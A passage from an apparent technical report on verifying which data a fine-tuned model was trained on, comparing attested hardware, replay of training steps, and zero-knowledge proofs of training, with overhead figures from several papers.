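4. It writes these hashes into a record, puts the record's own hash into a small field that the hardware report reserves for the program, and requests a report.
5. The hardware signs the measurement and the field together, with a key that leads back to the chip maker's certificates.

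The company checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. It then compares the hashes in the record with the model it received, the published base model and the dataset root in the lineage attestation.

The processor attests only that certain software was loaded and that this software filled in the field. The company can believe the field's contents about the letters and the training only if it knows what that software does. It can't learn this from the measurement alone, which is only a hash.

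*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) solves this problem for ordinary software builds. The system writes a SLSA record and puts its hash in the reserved field, so the hardware report also serves as the record's signature. Anyone can rebuild the virtual machine's image from public source code and get the same measurement. The company could likewise rebuild a public training image. If the trainer wants to keep its code secret, an auditor that both sides trust would have to rebuild the image.

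### Laminator's proof of training

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, applied this to machine learning, using SGX. Their system, Laminator, produces a statement called a proof of training. With slightly simplified symbols, it reads:

Sign("PoT", h(M), h(A), h(D), h(T)), where M ← Train(D, A, T)

- M is the finished model.
- A is the architecture, a file that gives the number and types of the model's layers.
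- D is the training dataset.
- T is the training configuration, which includes the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.
- h is a hash function, so the statement identifies all four without revealing them.
- "PoT" marks the statement as a proof of training, because Laminator also signs other kinds, such as statements about a model's accuracy.
- Sign is a signature with a key that nobody outside the protected hardware can use.
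- The arrow means that M came out of running the training procedure on D, A and T. Training involves chance, so a second run might give a different M.

The part after "where" is true because the enclave's code signs only after it has trained the model, and the measurement covers this code, the PyTorch machine-learning library and the other program files. The signature alone does not make it true. The recipient therefore needs a list of trusted measurements and the claims each may make. In the prototype, the researchers wrote this list into the checking program by hand.

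Laminator hashes each input file while copying it into protected memory, so the trainer cannot give the enclave one file to hash and a different one to train on.

Duddu and colleagues trained six models, with 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters, on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the census runs, which took about 11 seconds, and 0.01% or less to the others, which took hours. This overhead is negligible compared with that of a zero-knowledge proof. But the baseline runs were also inside the enclave, so the percentages exclude the slowdown from training there without a graphics processor. One text model with just under 2 million parameters, about 1/3,500 the size of the insurance model, took 59 hours to train on 37,500 reviews.

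### Adding the starting weights

Laminator's statement has no entry for a base model. It doesn't need one if the measured code always starts from random weights, but fine-tuning starts from an existing model. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to language models, on TDX and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Its fine-tuning statement adds the hash of the starting model. The statement also covers any adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model, because an adapter, like an altered base model, could carry over earlier training on undisclosed letters.

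Large datasets stay on disk, where the machine's owner could change them during the run. The system therefore hashes each record with its position number when training selects it, and multiplies the hashes into a running product. As with the sum in *Sentry*, the order doesn't affect the result. But a record used three times enters the product three times, so the final value also reflects how often the run used each record. This value isn't a Merkle root, and the system uses a separate signed statement to show that two different hashes came from the same dataset.

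Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned three models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a common method that trains only a small share of the weights. They report an overhead below 11% for common operations, compared with the same protected machine without hashing. The overhead is larger for work that does little computing per record. Calculating statistics on BookCorpus, a collection of book texts, took 332 minutes without hashing and 577 minutes with it when the dataset stayed on disk. That is 74% longer, though the paper reports a 42.5% overhead because it divides by the longer time. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, hashing took about three seconds.

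### Atlas and the steps around training

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel Labs, describes a framework that also covers the stages before and after training. Each stage runs in a trusted execution environment, alongside a program that hashes every input and output and signs a record with a key generated in the protected hardware. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, and all records go into a modified version of Sigstore's transparency log. The company, or a checking service acting for it, could follow this chain of records back from the finished model as far as its policy requires. If the base model's publisher had also used Atlas, the chain would continue past the end of the trainer's own record.

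The researchers tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Atlas increased training time by less than 8% in all their tests, mostly because it had to write the records. They call this analysis preliminary and plan fuller benchmarks. The prototype's hardware reports come from Intel processors, and the researchers say that attesting graphics processors remains difficult.

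Spoczynski and colleagues say that the complete record makes undeclared inputs and deliberate omissions detectable. This seems right for anything that passes through a monitored stage, but the record doesn't cover what a supplier such as Marlow Archives did before the first stage.

### What the report supports

Identity is the easiest of the four questions about the data to answer with these systems, because the measured code hashes the exact records it reads. A hardware report provides no evidence of the data's origin. Duddu and colleagues leave that to outside certifiers, whom the recipient has to trust separately.

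The report supports inclusion, the claim that the trainer used the declared letters. As with a SLSA record, somebody has to review the code to check that it doesn't ignore the letters. Here the measurement fixes the code, so one careful review covers every run with the same measurement. The reviewer also needs the settings themselves, because a hash only shows that they haven't changed. If a setting gave Marlow's letters a weight of zero, the code would read and hash all 200,000, but the model would learn nothing from them.

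Completeness depends on what the measured code can read. If it can open a network connection or a second disk, it can still train on letters that the report doesn't cover. The software that Laminator uses to run Python inside SGX by default lets the code open only files on a fixed list, which is part of the measurement. The system checks the hashes of files listed as "trusted", but files listed as "allowed" may contain anything. A reviewer should check every "allowed" entry and make sure that the code hashes whatever it reads from there.

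The company also has to account for the starting weights, including any adapter. As with an ordinary training record, it can compare the base model's hash with the published one. If the trainer trains further after the protected run, the delivered weights will no longer match the report. The claim still covers only the fine-tuning unless the base model's publisher also supplies a report.

### What the software does after launch

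A measurement describes the software as it was when the processor loaded it. If an attacker later exploits a bug to take over the program, the report will still carry the original measurement. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, point out that such bugs are common in widely used machine-learning libraries, including PyTorch. These bugs matter more when the trainer is the suspect, because the trainer supplies the input files and could use one to try to take over its own measured program.

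EVOLVE checks the program while it runs. Before deployment, a tool rewrites the program so that nearly every write to memory, and every jump to an address chosen at run time, goes through a small monitor in the virtual machine's firmware. The monitor checks that only the requested operation writes the output. It keeps four flags, which show whether the operation started, finished, avoided forbidden writes and avoided forbidden jumps. The flags go into the hardware report with the input and output, and the recipient accepts the result only if all four are set.

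On average, requests took 1.07 times as long with EVOLVE for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. In the worst case, they took 3.73 times as long. Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so models that do little calculation between writes slow down the most.

These figures are for inference, in which a finished model processes an input. EVOLVE's prototype has not trained anything. It ran small classifiers, none larger than 30 MB, on an ordinary processor, for tasks such as telling iris species apart. EVOLVE can't monitor the constant writes that training the insurance model would involve on a graphics processor. NVIDIA's drivers for protected graphics processors also need a full operating system, which the current design doesn't support. The averages therefore can't be used to estimate the overhead of monitoring a large training run.

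EVOLVE detects interference with the requested operation, so a training program written to read a second dataset could pass all four checks. The code would still need a separate review.

### From one processor to a cluster

Processor-only environments are too slow for training most language models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured the slowdown for differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the model. On the paper's language-model tasks, training entirely inside a protected processor took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on ordinary graphics processors. At that rate, the insurance model's two-and-a-quarter-hour run would take 18 to 21 hours, which a patient customer might accept, but a month-long run would take eight to nine months.

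Confidential graphics processors extend the protected area. They encrypt traffic to and from the main processor and issue their own signed report on their firmware and settings. NVIDIA's H100 was an early example, and PAL\*M showed that the H100 can support attested fine-tuning. Ge and colleagues consider only the newest hardware, such as NVIDIA's B200, fully equipped for training across several graphics processors.

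In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained two models on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential computing switched on and off.

| Model and number format | Protection off | Protection on | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
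| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture of experts is a model that uses only some of its parameters for each input. The calculations ran at full speed, and the delay came from encrypting the data that the graphics processors exchange. A 13% increase would add about 18 minutes to the insurance model's run. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, the company that developed Kettle, so they have an interest in low figures, but they describe the setup in enough detail for others to repeat the comparison. They didn't test whether the protection holds, or measure how long it takes to start up and produce the hardware report.

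Many trainers own older hardware, such as the A100 and RTX 4090, that lacks this protection, and Ge and colleagues doubt that companies will replace it quickly. They propose letting ordinary GPUs do most of the computation while a protected CPU keeps the model's state and recalculates randomly chosen steps. Training this way took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary differentially private training.

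The check is weaker for lineage because it was tuned to catch trainers that cheat often. In the experiments, cheating in fewer than 50 steps gained the trainer little, but in the insurance run, 50 steps is enough to train on 5,000 letters. A threshold that works well against a trainer who adds too little noise could therefore miss the kind of undisclosed data that the company's lawyers worry about.

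There is even less evidence for clusters. When the protection is on, a B200 can't send data directly to the network card, so traffic between machines has to go through the main processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the delay this adds. They expect a new standard for connecting devices to protected virtual machines to make this route unnecessary, but their system doesn't support the standard yet. An attested fine-tuning run on one server looks practical in 2026. The overhead is still unknown for the base model, which its publisher probably trained on many machines.

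### Who owns the machine

Cloud customers usually want this hardware because they don't trust the host. For example, a hospital rents a server to run its own software on patient records and wants to keep the cloud company's staff out. The hospital trusts the software because it chose it. The insurance company, however, needs protection from the party that wrote the software inside the protected area, and that party may also own the server.

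Duddu and colleagues assume that the trainer controls the operating system and everything else outside the enclave, and Ge and colleagues treat the trainer as the party likely to cheat. If the hardware works as intended, even an owner with full administrator rights can't alter the measured software or sign a false report. But Kettle, Atlas, PAL\*M and EVOLVE all exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and these attacks are easiest for whoever has the machine. A trainer who owns the server therefore has both the strongest motive to falsify the report and the best opportunity to do so.

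The company can reduce this risk by requiring the trainer to rent the hardware from a cloud provider. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure both support confidential graphics processors, and neither has an obvious reason to help a small trainer hide a few thousand letters. The company still has to trust the cloud provider to look after the machine, but that takes less trust than relying on the provider to write the whole training record.

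The company also needs evidence that the run took place at the cloud provider. The signature on a hardware report traces back to the chip maker, not the server's operator, so a valid report could come from a machine in the trainer's own office. The contract should require the cloud provider to identify the machine in a statement that the company can match to the report.

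## Repeating part of the training to check the record

A trainer can also support its training record without special hardware by letting someone else repeat part of the run, which is called replay. During the run, the trainer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and records which letters it used in each step. Afterwards, a verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded letters in the recorded order, and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. If the trainer added unrecorded letters to those steps, the weights should differ.

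Training the insurance model for 10,000 steps took two and a quarter hours. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, a verifier with the same hardware could rerun 5 of the 100 intervals in about seven minutes. The verifier would need only the 50,000 letters from those intervals, out of 1,000,000.

### Proof-of-learning

Replay came into machine learning as a way for developers to show that they had done the computing behind a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed using it to settle disputes over stolen models and to let companies check work they had handed to untrusted machines.

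Their proof contains the checkpoints, a list of the records used in each step, hashes of those records, and the training settings. The trainer encrypts it for the verifier, signs it and can enter it in a public register. The hashes allow the trainer to keep its data private until the verifier asks for particular records, because the trainer can't then invent records to fit. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) reduces the check to one condition, which must hold for each pair of neighbouring checkpoints:

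d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

- θᵢ and θᵢ₊₁ are the two checkpoints.
- xᵢ is the data that the trainer says it used between them.
- g is the training procedure, which the verifier runs again.
- d measures the distance between two sets of weights.
- ε is the tolerance, the largest distance that the verifier accepts.

Checking every pair would mean repeating the whole run, so Jia and colleagues rerun only the intervals in which the weights changed most. A forger who skips most of the work probably has to make larger changes between checkpoints than honest training usually produces. This is a sensible way to look for skipped work, but it is less suited to checking lineage, because training on a few undeclared letters needn't change the weights by an unusually large amount.

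The verifier also has to check the weights the run started from. For a model trained from scratch, a statistical test shows whether the starting weights look random. For a fine-tuned model, Jia and colleagues ask for an earlier proof covering the base model, so the proofs form a chain. The insurance company could at least compare the starting weights with the published base model, but a full chain would need checkpoints that the base model's publisher may not have saved or may not want to share.

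In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a public trust that would license training data to developers and replay parts of their training to check that they had used no other data. They conceded that the computing would be expensive, that developers might refuse to show their weights, and that no known method of choosing which intervals to replay had a formal security guarantee.

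Jia and colleagues argued that faking a proof would take at least as much computing as honest training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later work showed a dishonest developer can fake such proofs with little computing.

### Why honest reruns differ

The tolerance is there because two honest runs rarely produce identical weights. Computers round the results of their calculations to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the total. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example with the numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding them in that order and rounding to 16 bits gives 23.390625. Swapping the last two gives 23.375, because the exact sum lies almost halfway between the two results and a tiny error can change which way it rounds.

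A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads. Different types of processor split them differently, so rounding can give slightly different results, and these differences grow with each training step. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of NVIDIA processor with the same software version and random seed, and with every available setting for repeatable results turned on, but the weights still differed.

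A verifier with different hardware therefore has to accept a near match. Jia and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance at about the average size of a few updates. That seems loose for checking lineage, because one undeclared step moves the weights by about one update and could fall within the tolerance. A stricter tolerance would catch more undeclared steps but would also fail some honest trainers. Saving checkpoints more often helps because rounding errors have less time to grow, but each checkpoint of the insurance model takes up 14 GB. Saving one every 100 steps would take 1.4 TB, and saving one at every step would take 140 TB.

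Srivastava and colleagues found a way to do without the tolerance. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the results to 32 bits after each operation, which removes most of the differences between processors. Differences can remain when a value is close to the point between rounding up and rounding down, so the trainer records which way it rounded these values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. The method gave exactly the same weights on all three types of processor when training an image model with 23 million parameters and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

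Exactly reproducible training lets the trainer and an auditor compare hashes instead of weights. In this scheme, the auditor repeats the entire run and puts the hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree, as the trainer did. If the roots differ, they search down the trees for the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about 14 comparisons for 10,000 checkpoints. A judge can then rerun the step that produced that checkpoint to see who is right.

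This method requires a complete second run at higher precision, and the insurance model is about 60 times the size of GPT-2. It is simpler to use the same type of processor, software and settings as the trainer, since exact repetition is much easier on the same type of processor. The training record should therefore include all three. Liu and Tsai needed similar details to reproduce quantized files.

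### Different data, same weights

Even an exact match doesn't prove which data produced the weights, because different datasets can produce the same weights, just as different sets of points can have the same best-fit line. Each training step averages the adjustments computed from its 100 letters, so 100 different letters with the same average adjustment would change the weights in the same way. In principle, a trainer could declare a dataset it didn't use whose replay also ends at the delivered model.

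*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets two requirements for a "proof-of-training-data". Training on the declared data must lead from each checkpoint to the next, which is the only requirement that replay tests. The trainer must also be unable to find other data that would produce the same checkpoints.

They also assume a more determined cheater than Jia and colleagues did. Someone who falsely claims to have trained a model gains little if the forgery costs more than the training. But a trainer with 200,000 pirated letters to hide might pay for several extra runs, so the proof has to withstand as much computing as a trainer could realistically buy.

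Their remedy uses the random seed, the number from which a training program derives its starting weights and the order of its data. Trainers normally choose the seed themselves, like the 42 in the insurance model's training record. Choi and colleagues have the trainer compute it from the dataset instead:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the records, and ∘ means joining the hashes end to end. The trainer picks r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Changing one character in one letter gives a new seed and an unrelated order for all million letters. To craft a letter that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, the trainer would have to know what the weights will be when training reaches that letter. But those weights depend on the order of the letters, which itself depends on what the crafted letter says.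 A verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes alone.

This makes a second dataset hard to construct, though Choi and colleagues support that claim with an informal argument, not a proof. The seed also protects fine-tuning less than training from scratch. The insurance model has to start from the base model's weights, so the seed can fix only the order of the letters. The seed doesn't help when a model generates its own training data during the run, because the trainer can't hash data that doesn't exist yet.

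### Temporary overfitting

Choi and colleagues also wanted a test that took little enough compute to run on every checkpoint. Models usually do better on records they have trained on than on similar records they haven't seen, an effect called overfitting. In these experiments, the effect was strongest just after the model trained on a record and faded as training went on. Each checkpoint therefore carries a temporary trace of the data used just before it.

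The verifier measures this trace by subtracting the error on a given record from the average error on records that the trainer held out of training. The seed determines which records the trainer holds out. If a checkpoint supposedly follows the seventh interval but does no better on that interval's letters than on held-out letters, the trainer probably didn't train it on that interval's letters.

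The verifier measures the error on just four 1% samples for each interval. Measuring the error on a record takes about a third of the computing needed to train on it, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3% of the computing for the original run. For the insurance model, that would take under two minutes, not counting any replay. This test needs the checkpoints, unlike tests that use only the finished model.

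In the main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on web text for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints from three Pythia language models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The trace was clearer in the larger models. By the end of training, it was faint in the smallest model but still easy to see in the one with 1 billion parameters.

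| False account by the trainer | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Two separate runs presented as one | Caught by a jump in the weights and missing traces of earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | Caught by the overfitting test |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of an interval's declared data left out | Flagged by the overfitting test for replay, though the test worked poorly on the smallest Pythia model |
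| An interval with 50% more web text, or 5% more data in the form of computer code | Missed by the overfitting test, but visible in the size of the weight change and in replay |
| A modest amount of extra data in a few intervals | Not reliably caught |

The last row matters most to the insurance company's lawyers. The overfitting test can't find undeclared letters, because the verifier doesn't have them and so can't measure the model's error on them. Replay can expose small additions, and on the smallest Pythia model it revealed about 3% extra data in one interval. But the verifier has to rerun the right interval, and if the addition is small, the verifier may not know which one that is. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

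### The odds of catching a bad step

If nothing points to a particular interval, the verifier has to choose at random. Suppose it checks each step with probability p, independently of the others, and a check always exposes an invalid step. It then misses any one invalid step with probability 1 − p and misses all k of them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

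1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table applies this to the insurance run, assuming that the undeclared letters fill whole steps of 100.

| Invalid steps | Undeclared letters | Caught if p = 1% | Caught if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 500 | 5% | 23% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 63% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

The chance of detection depends on the number of invalid steps rather than the number of letters. If the trainer had mixed the same 5,000 letters into the run one per step, 5,000 steps would be invalid and a 1% check would almost certainly find one. A single undeclared letter makes only one step invalid, and the chance of finding that step is p. A random replay that finds no invalid steps is therefore good evidence against systematic use of undeclared data, but weak evidence that one particular letter wasn't in the training data.

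The formula does not include the length of the run. If the verifier checks the same share of steps, 50 invalid steps are as easy to find among 10 million as among 10,000. However, repeating 1% of a month-long run still takes about seven hours on the same machines.

The trainer must also commit to the record before the verifier chooses which steps to rerun, because a trainer that knew the choice in advance could keep those steps valid. With checkpoints every 100 steps, the verifier chooses whole intervals rather than individual steps. If all 50 invalid steps fall in the same interval, rerunning 5% of the intervals has only a 5% chance of finding them.

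### Training Witnesses

A system published as a preprint in September 2026 checks individual steps without storing a checkpoint for each. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have a small program run beside the training software, record every update and replay about 1% of them on the spot. The recipient gets a certificate and doesn't have to retrain anything. For each update, the program works through these steps:

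1. It records short fingerprints of the weights, of the batch of data and of the optimiser state, which is the set of running averages that the training software uses to set the size of each update.
2. The machine carries out the update, and the program fingerprints the new weights and the new optimiser state.
3. The program hashes these fingerprints together with the previous record and a one-time number for the run. The hash serves as a random draw that selects 1% of updates.
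4. If the draw selects this update, the program runs it again from the original weights, optimiser state and data, and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, which also contains the hash of the previous one, and replaces the signing key.

The trainer can't predict which updates the program will replay, because the selection depends on results the trainer has already committed to. Replaying the updates immediately on the same machine also avoids rounding differences between types of processor.

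The fingerprint of the weights has to be fast to compute, because a step of the insurance run takes less than a second. Hashing 14 GB took about two seconds on the larger machine in Sigstore's benchmark. Liu and Sharma hash a much smaller sketch of the weights, which the program makes by multiplying each layer's grid of weights by a fixed, narrow grid of random numbers. If the narrow grid has 40 columns, a trainer that wanted to swap the weights without changing the sketch would have to alter at least 41 weights in any row it changed, in exactly the right combination. The more weights it alters, the more likely it is that a spot check of individual weights will find one.

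The training step could also hide data, as in the earlier example, where a script downloads 5,000 extra letters. Liu and Sharma use a compiled version of the step, whose only changing inputs are the weights, the optimiser state and the declared batch. The program records the compiled step's hash and measures its size, because a very large one could contain a dataset.

The certificate also contains a hash of every run of consecutive tokens of a fixed length, including overlapping runs. Anyone with a passage at least that long can compute the same hashes from it and look them up. Small changes matter less than in a proof about a whole letter, because an extra space at the end would leave most of the hashes unchanged. A reworded copy would still go undetected. A stranger with the certificate could also use the hashes to test guesses about private letters.

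### What the tests found

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. They replaced, added and removed training data while the program replayed 1% of updates. When they changed as much data as earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, the program detected the changes almost every time. The detection rates closely matched the predicted ones. They also tried to alter a finished 100-million-parameter model without changing its sketch, but the sketch exposed all the altered models they report.

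For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, split across two NVIDIA H100 processors, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, the insurance run would take about 26 minutes longer, though no model of that size was tested. The test setting was also favourable, because processors that share a model spend part of their time waiting for data from each other, and the system does some of its copying during those waits. A single fully loaded processor has less idle time for copying.

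The guarantee that Liu and Sharma prove is weaker than the formula above. A replay compares the sketch, the full optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. If the trainer finds a change to the weights that leaves the sketch and optimiser state correct, only the single weight can expose it, and the chance of that depends on how many weights the trainer altered. Ordinary training on extra letters would also change the sketch, so the formula is a fair estimate for undeclared data, but it isn't a proven minimum against a trainer who designs an attack on the sketch.

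### What the certificate takes for granted

The verifier has to know the exact starting state, including the weights and optimiser state. The certificate does not cover earlier training, such as the base model's.

The system also depends on the trainer being unable to alter the attestation program, which runs on the trainer's own machine. In theory, a cryptographic proof could show that the program ran correctly. To save time, the working version instead uses obfuscation, a much weaker protection that scrambles the program to make its keys hard to extract and its behavior hard to change. Liu and Sharma gave a copy to an AI agent with instructions to forge a certificate, and it had not succeeded after eight hours, though a skilled and motivated attacker would have longer. They did not commission a full security audit, and they describe the protection of the surrounding Python code as "best-effort".

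Every attempt at training has to count, or a trainer could abandon a run as soon as a replay exposed it and start again. Liu and Sharma therefore treat an abandoned run as a failure. They also say that retrying would be impractical, because a trainer would need 100 full runs on average to get a clean certificate when each step has a 1% chance of being replayed. But their own formula gives a run with 100 invalid steps a 37% chance of passing, so the trainer would need fewer than three attempts on average. Counting abandoned runs as failures works only if somebody registers every attempt before it starts.

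What a recipient can check also depends on what the trainer discloses. If the model and the training data are both open, a verifier can check claims that a given record was used or left out. If only the weights are open, Liu and Sharma claim protection only against what they call inclusion attacks, in which the trainer uses data that it didn't declare. The insurance letters are private, so the company would have only this weaker protection unless the trainer opened the data to an auditor.

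All the published results come from Liu and Sharma's own tests. For now, the certificate is better suited to their original aim of letting researchers compare training runs on a public leaderboard than to a dispute in which one side has money at stake.

### Replaying the insurance run

The insurance model is small enough that the company may not need sampling. An auditor could rent the same type of server, repeat the entire fine-tuning run in two and a quarter hours and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the delivered model. If the software gives repeatable results, this would expose even one undeclared letter, whereas a 1% sample would miss it 99 times out of 100. The random seed should come from the dataset, to make it harder for the trainer to declare a substitute dataset that leads to the same weights.

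Access is more likely to be a problem than computing. The auditor would need all one million letters and the training code, and would have to agree to confidentiality terms that satisfy the trainer and its suppliers. If the trainer won't release the letters, the auditor could work on the trainer's premises or on a server that both sides trust. A matching result still wouldn't show that Marlow Archives had the right to sell its letters, because unlicensed copies of the same letters would produce the same result.

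Before training starts, the company should have a contract that requires the trainer to choose repeatable settings, compute the seed from the dataset and keep the exact software image. If the trainer discards the letters or lets the software choose a random order without recording it, nobody can repeat the run later.

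## Proving the training run without showing the data

If the trainer won't release the letters, a zero-knowledge proof can replace a repeated run. The proof is a file that convinces a recipient that somebody did a calculation correctly, without revealing the private numbers used in the calculation. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for training, which shows that a party trained a model correctly on a committed dataset and reveals nothing more about the model or the dataset.

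For the insurance model, the trainer would publish separate commitments to the letters, the starting weights and the final weights. It would then compute a proof that running the stated training algorithm on the committed letters turns the starting weights into the final ones. The company could check this proof without seeing any letters or checkpoints, and without trusting a chip maker.

### One training step as a list of equations

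The smallest possible model has a single weight, w, and predicts a number y by multiplying w by an input x. Suppose that w is 0.37 and that the training record is x = 1.25, y = 0.96. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step gives the new weight w′:

w′ = w − 0.1 × (w × x − y) × x

Most proof systems work with whole numbers, so the trainer writes every value in hundredths and rounds down after each multiplication. The proof then has to cover five equations.

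| Part of the step | Equation in hundredths | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 37 × 125 = 100 × 46 + 25 | 0.46 |
| Error | 46 − 96 = −50 | −0.50 |
| Gradient | −50 × 125 = 100 × (−63) + 50 | −0.63 |
| Change | 10 × (−63) = 100 × (−7) + 70 | −0.07 |
| New weight | 37 − (−7) = 44 | 0.44 |

The trainer keeps the weights and the record secret, but proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all five equations, that 37 is the committed starting weight, and that 125 and 96 are the committed record due at that step. The next step then starts from the weight 44. If the proof covers all 10,000 steps, it rules out the use of an undeclared letter at any of them, whereas replaying a sample of steps can miss one.

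### Why the proof takes so long to compute

Much of the extra work comes from rounding. The first equation leaves a remainder of 25, and the proof has to show that this remainder lies between 0 and 99. Otherwise the trainer could claim a prediction of 0.40 by writing 37 × 125 = 100 × 40 + 625, which is also true. This range check is not an addition or a multiplication, so one common solution is a lookup, in which the trainer proves that the remainder appears in a public table of permitted values. A graphics processor rounds as part of the multiplication, but in the proof each rounding adds new numbers and another check.

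Non-linear functions cause a similar problem. ReLU, a simple one, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) turns it into equations by splitting each number z into its size, |z|, and a marker s, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The proof shows that z = |z| × (2s − 1) and that the output is |z| × s. For z = −3, the size is 3, the marker is 0 and the output is 0. Language models also use more complicated functions, such as exponentials. For these, the trainer usually looks up each pair of input and output in a table, and the work needed for the proof grows with the number of lookups and the size of the table.

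Multiplying large grids of numbers, which takes up most of ordinary training, is easier to prove. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of about a million terms to 20 short rounds. In each round the checker supplies a random number and the prover must give a matching answer, which a cheating prover will almost certainly get wrong. The checker does very little work, but the prover must still go through every term.

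Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give two more reasons why these proofs are so demanding to compute. The numbers in a proof can be 256 bits long, while AI hardware is built for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one step of adapter training on a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about 2.9 TB of graphics memory in total. The work fits on an 80 GB processor only because the program handles one layer at a time.

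Rounding also affects which model the proof covers. Without rounding, the new weight in the example would be 0.432, not 0.44. Real systems use much finer units than hundredths, but the calculation they prove still differs slightly from the one a graphics processor normally does. The trainer therefore can't run ordinary training, prove the whole-number version afterwards and expect the hashes to match. It has to deliver the weights from the proven calculation, either as they are or converted by a method the company can repeat.

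### From logistic regression to language models

The early results are now mostly of historical interest. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the first practical protocols, such as that of Garg and co-authors (2023), were largely limited to demonstration models like logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and co-authors, 2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition network.

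zkDL, published as a preprint in July 2023, took less than a second per step for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters and 64 small images per step. It saves time by stacking similar calculations from different layers and steps and proving them together, in any order. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the number of calculations. Its time looks far better than Kaizen's, but the two systems used different networks and proof methods, so the figures don't show which is faster on the same job.

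At one second per step, proving 10,000 steps would take 2 hours and 47 minutes. The insurance model is 700 times as large as zkDL's network, so the proof would take 81 days if the time grew in proportion to size. This is only a rough estimate, because zkDL's timings come from an image network. A language model compares the tokens in a text with one another, so part of its work grows with the square of the text's length.

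*VeriLoRA* (2025) proves an entire fine-tuning step and reports timings for models with billions of parameters, provided the trainer changes only an adapter and leaves the base model fixed. Xia and colleagues ran its code on one NVIDIA A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory.

| Parameters | Input length | Time to prove one step | Time to check it | Peak graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64 tokens | 38 s | 11.6 s | 13.6 GB |
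| 7 billion | 512 tokens | 76 s | 17.7 s | 18.5 GB |
| 7 billion | 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 39.7 s | 39.9 GB |
| 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 327 s | 46.9 s | 56.2 GB |

Proving time depends more on input length than on model size here. Increasing the model from 7 to 13 billion parameters adds less than a third to the proving time, while lengthening the input from 64 to 2,048 tokens multiplies it by almost seven. The part of the proof that involves the fixed weights takes about 11.5 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model at any input length. Scaling up zkDL's time by the number of parameters was therefore the wrong way to estimate the time for this kind of fine-tuning.

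At 253 seconds per step, proving the insurance run would take 29 days on one processor, though the run itself took two and a quarter hours. The trainer could shorten the wait by saving the adapter after every step and dividing the steps among many processors. Checking 10,000 separate proofs would take 4.6 days, about 49 times as long as repeating the run, so the proofs would keep the letters private but save the company no time. Attested hardware would need far less computing, if the company is willing to trust the chip maker.

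Even the 29-day estimate could be too low. Each step of the insurance run processes 100 letters of 300 tokens each, or 30,000 tokens, about 15 times as many as a single input of 2,048. Wang also co-wrote VeriLoRA, so these timings aren't an outside replication, though they are less favorable than the original ones. The original timings were at most 249 seconds per step for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

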